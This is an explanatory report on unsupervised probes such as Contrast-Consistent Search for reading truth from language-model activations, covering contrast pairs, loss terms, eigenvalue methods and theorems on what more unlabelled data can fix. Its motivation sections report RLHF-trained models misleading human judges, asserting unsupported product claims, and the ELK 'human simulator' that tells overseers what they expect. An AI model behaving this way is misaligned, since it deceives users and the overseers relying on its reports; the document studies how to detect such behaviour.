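# Finding what language models know without labels: does more data make unsupervised probes more reliable?

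## The problem: reading a model's knowledge without an answer key

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. To do this, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, and some of these vary with whether the text is true. Researchers read them with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the activations without changing the language model. Training a probe normally requires an answer key, a set of statements that people have already marked true or false. An unsupervised probe doesn't need one. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method for training such a probe, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). Unlabelled examples are easy to collect, so it matters whether more of them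 make an unsupervised probe more reliable or only make it track more consistently whatever feature it happened to find.

### Why not just ask the model?

Asking a language model a question often gets a true answer, but it fails in a predictable way when training rewards something other than truth. Language models are first trained to imitate human text, which contains many mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 repeated that you smash a mirror, while the largest gave the superstition about seven years of bad luck. The best model at the time avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person, and the largest models generally did worst.

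Those models are obsolete, but Lin and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of false answer still holds. GPT-3 also gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643) because it was unable to multiply them. The mirror answer was an "imitative falsehood", a false answer that training made likely because the training text contains it. A probe cannot recover a product that the model never computed, but it may be able to recover the true answer about the mirror.

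Later training can widen the gap. Developers usually tune a model on human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and approval depends on what the rater can check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to judge answers about a long text and ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, the judges' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, while correctness barely changed. Training with a reward built for the reading task raised the share of wrong answers that judges accepted on that task from 41.0% to 65.1%.

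Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied how RLHF changes the link between a model's claims and its own estimate of the facts. When a model acting as a shopping assistant had no information on whether a product had the feature the customer wanted, it claimed the feature was there in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after. Liang and colleagues attribute this mostly to the model becoming less committed to reporting the truth, with much less damage to the estimate itself. But they took that estimate from the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers, so the result compares two kinds of output and doesn't show what the model's activations represent.

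*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about activations. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions and compared ways of ranking right answers above wrong ones. A linear classifier on the activations beat every ranking based on the model's output probabilities, by a relative 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma but only 14% for Meta's Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer wrongly whenever a keyword appeared, and probes on the middle layers still recovered the right answer.

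Two papers give reasons for caution here. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) argue that when a probe beats the model's output, the explanation is more likely to be better calibration (confidence that matches how often the answer is right) than hidden knowledge. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that a user's stated opinion can change the activations in the model's late layers as well as its answer. Copying activations from a prompt without the opinion into one with it made the model defer to the user less, so the opinion had changed the internal state that a probe would read. In this literature, "knowledge" therefore means only information about the correct answer that a simple classifier can extract.

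### Where the labels run out

If people could label everything, supervised probes would be enough. People can label simple statements, such as those about cats, but harder cases often lack labels. Varma (2024), in a talk titled *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, said that as AI systems get stronger, measuring how well they perform stays easier than finding out why, so labels are missing in the very cases where the risk is higher. Wrong labels are also a problem, because a probe trained on labels from people who believe that breaking a mirror brings bad luck learns to predict what people believe rather than what is true.

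Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this into a research problem, usually shortened to ELK, in the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Some sequences tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears safe after a thief has taken it. To predict that image correctly, the model must somehow represent the tampering. The task is to train a "reporter" that answers questions from this internal information, with labels only for scenes simple enough for people to understand. Two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" reports what the model itself represents about the scene, and a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would conclude. Both give the same answers on every scene that people label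 correctly, so their training loss is identical on those scenes, and any labelling mistakes favour the human simulator.

That leaves two broad strategies. One is to train on easy labelled questions and hope that the result carries over to hard ones. The other, which Burns and colleagues chose, is to use no labels, betting that truth has a logical structure that few other features inside a language model share. They also set a less ambitious goal than Christiano and colleagues, who want a method that works in the worst case. Burns and colleagues treat the problem as an experimental one and think existing models can be used to make progress on it.

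### From a question to a probe

A contrast pair is a yes-or-no question written out twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two texts is true and the other is false, and a researcher can rely on that without knowing the correct answer.

Each layer of the language model computes a vector, a list of numbers, for every token in each text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. Researchers usually pick one layer and keep only the vector at the last token, because in models of this kind only the last position can draw on the whole text. The cats question yields two vectors, φ(x⁺) for the "Yes" text and φ(x⁻) for the "No" text.

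A linear probe turns such a vector into a probability:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

θ is a list of weights, one for each number in the vector, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. θ is also a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a text lies. If true statements lie towards one end and false ones towards the other, θ is a truth direction.

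With labels, training adjusts θ and b until the probe gives correct answers a high probability and incorrect ones a low probability, so "Are cats mammals? Yes" scores high and "Are cats mammals? No" scores low. Without labels, training can use only the fact that the texts come in pairs. CCS looks for a θ that gives the two texts in each pair probabilities that are close to 0 or 1 and sum to one. A simpler method takes the direction along which the differences between paired vectors vary most. If the finished probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.1 to the "No" text, its answer to the question is "Yes".

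A probe can fail because it is applied at a layer where the information it needs isn't readable. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained supervised probes at every layer and found that simple facts about cities became readable early in the network, while the correctness of sums became readable much later.

### Keeping score

Researchers still need labels to test whether an unsupervised probe works. They take a dataset with known answers, hide those answers during training, and then use them to score the probe on unseen examples. Burns and colleagues drew 1,000 examples from most of their ten datasets, trained on 60% and tested on the rest.

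Accuracy is the share of test questions that the probe gets right, and it depends on the cut-off between "true" and "false". The other common measure, AUROC, doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Three true statements and two false ones make six pairs, and a probe that orders five of them correctly has an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

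Neither number means much without a supervised ceiling and a random probe to compare it with. The supervised ceiling is the score of a probe trained with correct labels on the same activations, and it shows how much a probe of that kind could extract. When Burns and colleagues tested models from 2022 and earlier, the ceiling averaged 83.7% and CCS reached 71.2%, so going without labels lowered the score by about 12 points. The random probe, which has random weights and no training, marks the low end.

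An unsupervised probe can still depend on labels through choices such as which layer to use. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used the layer where CCS did best on a standard set of maths problems. This is a reasonable choice, but it requires an answer key. They also point out that the tasks for which people want these probes have no held-out labels, so a probe may fail on them without anyone noticing.

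### The sign problem

A reversed version of the probe from the cats example would give 0.1 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No". These probabilities still sum to one and are just as confident. Nothing in the unlabelled data distinguishes the two versions, and adding more pairs does not help because each pair has the same symmetry. At best, the method sorts statements into two groups without identifying which group is true.

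Burns and colleagues dealt with this by scoring both assignments on the test set and reporting the better one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) did the same in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, and Canavan and colleagues choose the sign that gives the higher AUROC. Roger (2023) pointed out in *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find* that choosing the better assignment uses one bit of information from the test labels and raises a random guesser's score above 50%.

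If a guesser's raw accuracy is a, its reported score is the larger of a and 1 − a, which is never below one half. If the guesser tosses a coin for each of four questions, it gets all four right or all four wrong one time in eight, for a reported score of 100%. Half the time it gets one or three right, for 75%, and three-eighths of the time it gets two right, for 50%. The average reported score is 68.75%. With a larger number n of questions, the expected score exceeds one half by roughly 1/√(2πn), so it is about 54% with 100 questions and 52% with 400.

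Random guessing therefore gains little from the swap once the test set is large. A random probe gains more because it applies the same random direction to every question. If truth is prominent in the activations, that direction will tend to correlate with it, positively or negatively, across the whole test set. Suppose half of all random directions classify 70% of the questions correctly and the other half 30%. Their average accuracy is 50%, but after the swap every one of them scores 70%, however large the test set is. This is why Roger, whose untrained probes scored well above 50%, recommends them as the baseline instead of random guessing.

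A missing sign is easier to fix than the other difficulties. If a probe sorts statements correctly nine times out of ten, a single labelled question picks the right sign nine times out of ten, and a handful makes it nearly certain. Burns and colleagues also sketch a method that needs no labels, which is to join two statements from opposite groups with "and". The combined statement must be false, so whichever group the probe puts it in is the false one. This works only if the model can evaluate combined statements and the two groups do divide by truth.

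The sign can also differ from one kind of statement to another. Poulis and colleagues used labels to train a probe on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, its AUROC was close to 0, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. Taking the better of the two signs would make that score almost perfect, but on a mixture of plain and negated sentences, neither sign would be right for both kinds.

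### What "more data" can mean

Studies of unsupervised probes use "more data" for at least four different things:

- More examples of one kind. To the question about cats, a researcher adds questions about sharks and bats from the same source and in the same wording.
- More wordings of the same questions, so that the probe also sees "True or false: cats are mammals". Burns and colleagues used between 8 and 13 wordings per dataset. This adds text without adding facts.
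- More varied datasets. In one version of their experiment Burns and colleagues trained a probe on all their datasets at once, from film reviews to common-sense reasoning.
- More uncurated data with a different make-up. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets between the two answers, and data from actual use seldom come that way. Someone who wants to catch malicious code will mostly collect harmless code. Canavan and colleagues imitate this with training sets in which 99% or 100% of the command sequences are safe.

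How much the language model itself has been trained is a separate question, because it changes what a probe can find. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) tracked a very small model as it trained on made-up facts in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of examples, but true and false statements became linearly separable only after about 7,500. A probe applied in between would have found no truth direction, however many examples it had. In the rest of this report, "training data" means the unlabelled examples used to train the probe.

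### Two kinds of error

Sampling error comes from training the probe on few examples. With a few hundred contrast pairs and 4,096 numbers in each vector, many directions fit the pairs by chance and fail on new ones. Roger saw this in CCS probes that met the consistency requirement on their training pairs but often violated it on test pairs. More examples of the same kind reduce this error because fewer directions fit a larger set by chance.

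Identification error arises because several features can satisfy the training objective equally well. Farquhar and colleagues added a sentence to each film review in which a character called Alice gives a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion of the film. The contrast pair for each review offers the answers "positive" and "negative". One answer matches the review's sentiment and one, sometimes the same one, matches Alice's opinion. A probe that tracks Alice's opinion can therefore be as consistent and confident as a probe that tracks the review's sentiment, and adding ten thousand more reviews with the same kind of sentence would not change this.

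Labels on the reviews Alice gets wrong would show whether a probe tracks the correct answer or Alice's opinion. Without labels, those reviews show only that the data can be divided in two ways, and which one the probe learns depends on other influences on training, such as which feature stands out more in the activations. More data of the same kind should still make probes trained on different samples agree more closely. That agreement will look like reliability even if the probes have all learned Alice's opinion.

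## How the probes are trained

CCS trains a linear probe by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far the probe's probabilities for contrast pairs are from being consistent and confident. Burns and colleagues designed the loss to single out truth, but later experiments suggest that much of the method's accuracy comes from the pairs themselves and from a side effect of one term in the loss.

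### Building the pairs

Yes-or-no contrast pairs can be written without knowing the correct answer, but some other kinds of pair cannot. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses pairs of statements in which one completion is factually correct and the other is not. It counts writing these pairs as a supervised step because the writer has to know which completion is correct. After that, the method uses only the fact that the two statements differ in truth value, not which one is true.

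Labels can also enter through the choice of options. DBpedia is a collection of encyclopedia entries sorted into 14 topics. To turn it into a two-way choice, Farquhar and colleagues followed Burns and colleagues in offering the correct topic and one of the other 13, chosen at random. Including the correct topic requires knowing the label. If both options were drawn at random, both would usually be wrong, leaving no true text in the pair for a probe to find.

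### Subtracting the averages

The two texts in a pair differ in their final word as well as in whether they are true, and the final word often affects the activations much more than truth does.

Suppose that ending in "Yes" adds 10 to a text's position along some direction in activation space and ending in "No" subtracts 10, while being true adds 1 and being false subtracts 1. The texts "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" then lie at 11 and −11. For "Are sharks mammals?", where the correct answer is "No", the "Yes" text lies at 9 and the "No" text at −9. A probe using this direction would give every "Yes" text a probability near 1 and every "No" text a probability near 0, so it would be consistent and confident while answering "Yes" to every question.

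Burns and colleagues therefore compute the mean vector of all the "Yes" texts, μ⁺, and the mean of all the "No" texts, μ⁻, and subtract each from its own group:

u = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

v = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

If half the questions have the answer "Yes", the means in the example are 10 and −10. Subtracting them moves the cats pair to 1 and −1 and the sharks pair to −1 and 1, so only truth still separates the texts. When a dataset has several wordings, Burns and colleagues do this separately for each wording.

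The subtraction works this cleanly only because the answers are balanced. If nine in ten of the correct answers were "Yes", most "Yes" texts would be true, and their mean would be 10.8 instead of 10. Subtracting it would leave the cats pair at 0.2 and −0.2 and the sharks pair at −1.8 and 1.8. The signs would still be right, but the variance along the truth direction would fall from 1 to 0.36, because the mean would include part of the truth signal. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* notes that the original experiments all used balanced training sets, so they couldn't have revealed this dependence.

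Burns and colleagues also rescale the vectors, though they describe this step as less important. Farquhar and colleagues divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. This changes how much the activations vary in each direction, so it can affect any method that searches for high variance.

### The loss

The probe converts the two centred vectors into probabilities, p⁺ = σ(θ · u + b) and p⁻ = σ(θ · v + b). For each pair, the CCS loss adds two terms:

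consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. On its own, it allows a useless solution in which the probe gives every text a probability of 0.5. The confidence term rules this out because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Without the consistency term, however, the probe could minimize the confidence term by calling every text false, which is also useless. Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence term as a second logical requirement, that every statement must be either true or false.

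A pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 has a consistency loss of (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that outputs the same value k for every text has a loss of (2k − 1)² + k² = 5k² − 4k + 1. This loss is 0.25 at k = 0.5 and reaches its minimum, 0.20, at k = 0.4. A trained probe with a loss above 0.20 on new pairs therefore does worse, by this measure, than a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text.

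There is no good reason for the best constant to be 0.4 rather than 0.6. It comes from the confidence term, which looks for probabilities near 0 and ignores those near 1, and so biases the probe downwards. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by checking both ends of the range:

symmetrised confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

The table compares the total loss under the two versions.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Original total | Symmetrised total |
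|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The pairs in the first two rows have sums that differ from one by 0.1, in opposite directions. The original loss penalises the first pair more than twice as heavily as the second, while the symmetrised loss penalises them equally. Both versions are in use under the same name. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) gives the original formula.

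### Fitting the probe and reading its answer

No formula gives the θ and b that minimise the CCS loss, so researchers use gradient descent, starting from random values and repeatedly making small changes that lower the loss. Burns and colleagues run 1,000 passes over the training pairs from each of ten random starts and keep the run with the lowest loss, which they can identify without labels. Farquhar and colleagues instead report the results of all 50 of their random starts to assess how robust the method is.

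*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for training these probes, provides a version with a faster optimiser. It also uses Platt scaling to determine the probe's sign. Platt scaling is a standard technique that rescales a classifier's scores, normally by fitting them to labelled examples.

Once trained, the probe gives two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes": p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Because training only encourages consistency and does not enforce it, the two can differ, so Burns and colleagues average them:

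p̃ = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, this gives ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, and the answer is "Yes".

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, showed that this rule reduces to something simpler. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Since σ always increases and b is the same for both texts, that happens exactly when

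θ · (u − v) > 0

The answer depends only on the difference between the two vectors. The constant b drops out, and a shift that moves both texts equally far along θ doesn't change the answer. A probe that gives the two texts probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 of being true still answers "Yes", even though it badly fails the consistency requirement. A probe can therefore have a high loss on new questions and still be accurate.

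The probe also doesn't have to separate all true texts from all false ones. Suppose the true text about cats is at 6 and the false one at 4, while the true text about sharks is at −4 and the false one at −6. No single cut-off puts both true texts on one side and both false texts on the other, yet the true text is higher in each pair. Fry and colleagues found real activations with this pattern in T5, a language model from 2019.

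They also recommend not reading the outputs as probabilities. Their example is UnifiedQA, a 2020 question-answering model with an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that produces the answer. On questions about short passages, the probe on the encoder gave more confident outputs than the probe on the decoder, but it was right only 52% of the time, compared with 98% for the decoder probe. At prediction time, Canavan and colleagues use the projected difference itself as the truth score instead of probabilities.

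### Methods that use only the differences

If the answer depends only on the difference d = u − v, it makes sense to look for the truth direction in these differences. The two texts in a pair differ only in the final answer, and the average effect of that answer's wording has already been subtracted. Burns and colleagues reason that most of what remains should relate to truth.

Burns and colleagues' principal component method, CRC-TPC, finds the unit vector w that maximises the variance of w · d. The sign of w · d then determines whether the answer is "Yes" or "No", though which sign means "Yes" must still be settled. The method has no consistency term, confidence term or sigmoid. In their tests, its accuracy was on average about one percentage point below that of CCS.

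The result is less surprising in light of an identity from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Let s = w · u and t = w · v be the positions of the two texts along the direction. Then

Var(s − t) = Var(s) + Var(t) − 2 Cov(s, t)

The first two terms are large when the texts are spread widely, which resembles confidence. The last term is large when s is high whenever t is low, which resembles consistency. The method therefore trains the probe for both properties without setting a separate goal for each.

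Pairs with long difference vectors count for more, in proportion to the square of their length. This is a weakness because if long sentences produced long differences, they would dominate the result. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* tested this on four small models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families by rescaling every difference to the same length. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.966 and 0.984, so long differences did not dominate the result in these models.

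Burns and colleagues raised a more basic objection, which is that variance is partly arbitrary. A network can represent a feature on a larger scale and shrink it again in the next layer without changing its behaviour. Their other method, bimodal salience search, avoids this by looking for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups, whatever the distance between them. It minimises

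[variance of the negative values of w · d + variance of the positive values] / total variance

If four differences lie at −3.1, −2.9, 2.9 and 3.1, each group has a variance of 0.01 and the total variance is 9.01, so the loss is (0.01 + 0.01)/9.01, or about 0.002. If they lie at −3, −1, 1 and 3, each group has a variance of 1 and the total variance is 5, so the loss is (1 + 1)/5, or 0.4. Doubling all the values changes neither loss. The disadvantage of this method is that the search again needs random starts, and Burns and colleagues use 20. The method's average accuracy was almost the same as that of the principal component method.

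### What each term of the loss does

If simple variance does nearly as well as a loss based on the logic of truth, the loss may not work for the reason its designers gave. Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested this in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* by removing one term of the loss at a time. They trained probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b (2023), with the symmetrised confidence term and 30 random starts per dataset. The table gives the average accuracies (%).

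| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

Removing the consistency term barely changes accuracy on most of these datasets and lowers it by six points at most, while removing the confidence term lowers it by 26 to 35 points. The consistency term expresses the idea behind the method, that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, but it contributes much less than the confidence term, which Burns and colleagues added to block a useless solution. Schouten and Bloem ran this test only on datasets where the full method already worked well, so it doesn't show which term matters more on harder ones.

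Schouten and Bloem changed the training so that probes could not settle on the useless solution of always answering 0.5. A linear probe does this when θ is zero or points in a direction along which the training activations don't vary. Such directions exist whenever there are fewer texts than dimensions. Schouten and Bloem ruled out both cases by fixing the length of θ at 1 and removing those directions. On the cities dataset, probes trained for consistency alone, without a confidence term, then scored 67%, no better than before. The changes also made no difference to probes trained with both terms.

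Their explanation is that consistency is too easy to achieve in directions along which the texts barely vary. If the two texts in a pair lie at 0.02 and 0.01 along a direction, the sigmoid turns these values into 0.505 and 0.5025, which sum to almost exactly one, for a consistency loss of about 0.00006. A direction that separates the texts clearly, placing them at 2 and −1.8, gives probabilities of 0.881 and 0.142 and a consistency loss of about 0.0005, nine times as high. The consistency loss therefore favors the direction with almost no information.

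The confidence term reverses the ranking, at about 0.245 for the first direction and 0.014 for the second. It is small only when the activations lie far from zero along the direction, which requires high variance. Schouten and Bloem confirmed this on the film reviews by comparing the trained directions with the principal components of the activations. Probes trained for consistency alone had almost no overlap with the first few components, while those trained for confidence alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first component. Full CCS fell in between.

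High variance helps because researchers make pairs whose two members differ mainly in one feature. That feature therefore tends to be among the most prominent in the data, especially at the token that contains the answer. But the confidence term favours high-variance directions even when truth isn't one of them.

### Solving for the direction

Schouten and Bloem conclude that training should choose a direction by its consistency relative to the amount of variation along it. The values of the two texts in each pair along that direction should add up to nearly zero, compared with how far each value lies from zero.

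For a direction w of length 1, s and t are again the positions of the two texts. If w separates them perfectly, they lie at equal distances on opposite sides of zero. Their sum is then zero and their difference is large. A natural measure of how much they vary overall is s² + t², and subtracting it from the squared sum and the squared difference gives

(s + t)² − (s² + t²) = 2st

(s − t)² − (s² + t²) = −2st

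Making the sum relatively small is therefore the same task as making the difference relatively large. Both mean finding the direction along which the product st, added up over all pairs, is as negative as possible. In the last example, −2st is 7.2 for the informative direction and −0.0004 for the other, so the informative direction meets this criterion far better.

To solve this for all directions at once, stack the vectors u as the rows of a matrix U and the vectors v as the rows of V. The total of −2st over all pairs is then

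wᵀAw, where A = −(UᵀV + VᵀU)

A is a symmetric matrix with one row and one column for each number in an activation vector. It has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Each eigenvector v satisfies Av = kv, where the number k is its eigenvalue. Any direction w of length 1 is a combination of these eigenvectors, and wᵀAw is a weighted average of their eigenvalues, so it can't exceed the largest one. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue reaches this maximum, so it is the best direction.

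The method needs no random start because a standard algorithm computes the top eigenvector of A. The same pairs always give the same direction, apart from its sign, unless there is an exact tie for the largest eigenvalue. The CCS loss contains sigmoids and a min function, so it can have several local minima, and the result of gradient descent may depend on the starting point. The principal component method is also an eigenvalue problem, with the covariance matrix of the differences in place of A. EleutherAI proved the same result for a broader family of objectives and noted the practical advantage that a program can update the matrix as new pairs arrive without making it larger.

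The eigenvalue method matched CCS almost exactly where CCS reliably reached the same accuracy from every starting point, and fell between CCS's best and worst runs where the result depended on the starting point. It also succeeded in some cases where the principal component method failed. When Schouten and Bloem took activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer itself, the principal component method scored 51% on the cities dataset and the eigenvalue method scored 99%. The principal component method missed the truth direction because it was the second principal component of the differences, which scored 97%.

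For example, suppose that s and t vary independently along a direction unrelated to truth, each with a variance of 10. The average of (s − t)² is then 20. Along the truth direction, one text in each pair lies at 2 and the other at −2, so (s − t)² is 16. The principal component method therefore selects the unrelated direction. The average of −2st is 0 along the unrelated direction and 8 along the truth direction, so the eigenvalue method selects the truth direction.

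Subtraction doesn't fully remove the advantage of high-variance directions, because doubling both s and t quadruples −2st. Schouten and Bloem also tried dividing by s² + t² instead of subtracting it, which makes the score independent of scale. The two versions had similar accuracy on most datasets. But if there are fewer texts than dimensions, many directions can reach the best possible ratio on the training pairs by chance.

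Schouten and Bloem distinguish two directions that the method might find. One is the direction that best separates true texts from false ones. The other is the direction in which a false text's activations would have to move for the model to treat the text as true. The two can differ when the model represents truth along a direction that overlaps with another feature. Schouten and Bloem had hoped that using sums would find the first and using differences the second, but the algebra above gives the same answer for both, so neither version shows which kind of direction the method has found.

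### From principal components to CCS

Fry and colleagues had already written down a loss that connects these methods. Their midpoint-displacement loss uses the same sums and differences, with a weight λ between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between them:

λ(s + t)² − (1 − λ)(s − t)²

averaged over all pairs, with w again of length 1. Half of s + t is the midpoint of the pair and s − t is its displacement, so a low loss means midpoints near zero and large displacements. Multiplying out the brackets gives

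2st + (2λ − 1)(s² + t²)

At λ = 0, minimising this loss is equivalent to the principal component method. At λ = ½, the second part vanishes, leaving Schouten and Bloem's eigenvalue problem. At λ = 1, the loss depends only on the midpoint and has the same weakness as the consistency term alone, because any direction with little variation gives a low loss.

Fry and colleagues searched for the λ whose probes pointed most nearly in the same direction as CCS probes. On five datasets and three models from 2021 and earlier, the best value was always at least 0.9. CCS therefore behaves like a method that puts most of its weight on small midpoints and only a little on large displacements. This is compatible with Schouten and Bloem's result, because a little weight on displacement is enough to exclude directions in which nothing varies. In the earlier example, with λ = 0.98, the loss is about 0.001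 for the uninformative direction and −0.25 for the informative one.

The probes were close to CCS probes but not identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.63, compared with 0.78 between CCS probes from different random starts. When Fry and colleagues chose λ for accuracy instead, the probes beat CCS by about four points on average, and the best λ was often close to 0, where the method is nearly the same as principal components. Choosing λ this way requires labels, so the improved version is not unsupervised.

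The principal component probes in the same experiment were slightly more accurate than CCS on average, yet their cosine similarity with the CCS probes was only 0.17. Very different directions can therefore answer the questions about equally well. Fry and colleagues take this as evidence that CCS succeeds because of the contrast pairs, and that the exact form of the loss is not essential.

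## What theory says more data can and cannot fix

If very different directions can be used to answer the same questions roughly equally well, a low loss is weak evidence about which direction training has found. Farquhar and colleagues formalized this in two theorems about CCS. Both theorems apply to each contrast pair separately, so they hold for any number of pairs. They don't rule out more data helping in other ways, mainly by reducing sampling error.

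### Any yes/no property can reach a loss of zero

Take any yes/no property of a question and write h(q) = 1 if the question has it and h(q) = 0 if it doesn't. The property need not have anything to do with the answer. It could be whether the question contains an even number of letters. Now define a probe that outputs

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The first theorem is that this probe has the lowest possible CCS loss. The proof only requires putting these values into the two terms:

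consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The confidence term is zero because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The loss is a sum of squares, so no probe can have a lower loss. The probe's averaged answer is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, so it answers "Yes" exactly when the question has the property.

"Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so the letter-counting probe answers "Yes", which is right. It also answers "Yes" about sharks (16 letters) and "No" about goats (15 letters), both wrongly, but its loss is zero on all three questions.

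There are 2ⁿ ways to answer n yes/no questions, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ for 600 questions. Each way corresponds to some property h, so each has a probe with zero loss, but only one is correct on every question. Adding an unlabelled question doubles the number of ways and rules none out, whereas adding a labelled question rules out half of them.

### Turning one probe into another

A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so no trained CCS probe exactly matches the probes above. The second theorem covers probes with any outputs. Given any probe p and any property g, one can construct a new probe that has the same loss as p but answers according to g.

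The construction leaves both probabilities alone on every question where p's answer already matches g. On the other questions, it replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. Farquhar and colleagues write this with a continuous version of "exclusive or",

a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

which equals a when b is 0 and 1 − a when b is 1.

It remains to check that the replacement doesn't change the loss. The consistency term becomes

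[(1 − p⁺) − (1 − (1 − p⁻))]² = [1 − p⁺ − p⁻]² = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

which is what it was before. The symmetrised confidence term squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The replacement only changes the order of these four numbers, so the smallest stays the same. The averaged answer, meanwhile, changes from p̃ to 1 − p̃, so "Yes" becomes "No" and vice versa.

For example, a pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 has a symmetrised loss of 0.02 and gives the answer "Yes". The replacement changes the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.8, which leaves the loss at 0.02 but changes the answer to "No".

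The proof has a small gap when p̃ is exactly 0.5, because 1 − p̃ is then also 0.5 and the answer doesn't flip. Real probes almost never produce exact ties, so this makes no practical difference. But the theorem requires the symmetrised loss. Under the original formula, which is biased towards low probabilities, the loss in the example falls from 0.05 to 0.02.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems are easy to prove because they allow the probe to be any function of the text. But as Farquhar and colleagues point out, this means the theorems don't show that a linear probe can express a given property, or that training would find such a probe if one exists.

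The restriction to linear probes excludes a lot. The letter-counting probe has to combine two facts about each text, namely whether the letter count is even and whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". Suppose the model represents each fact along its own direction. An even count then adds some amount A to a linear probe's score, and ending in "No" adds some amount B:

| Text | Score | Output the theorem requires |
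|---|---|---|
| Odd count, "Yes" | c | Low |
| Even count, "Yes" | c + A | High |
| Odd count, "No" | c + B | High |
| Even count, "No" | c + A + B | Low |

The two scores that should be high add up to 2c + A + B, and so do the two that should be low. No cut-off can therefore have both high scores above it and both low scores below it. A linear probe can express the property only if the activations contain a separate direction for the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the two facts.

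Truth has the same form, since "Are cats mammals? No" is false because of how the correct answer combines with the last word. CCS can work only if the model represents this combination linearly, and it goes wrong if the model does the same for other properties. The forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* found that linear probes on Meta's LLaMA-2-13B (2023) could read many such combinations, including some with no apparent use to the model. One suggested explanation is that the model computes a feature slightly differently when another is present. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a small systematic difference can be enough for a probe to read the combination. Participants in the discussion expected most of these directions to be much less salient than ordinary features. If so, an unsupervised probe would seldom select them, although the later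 experiments with planted words show that it sometimes does.

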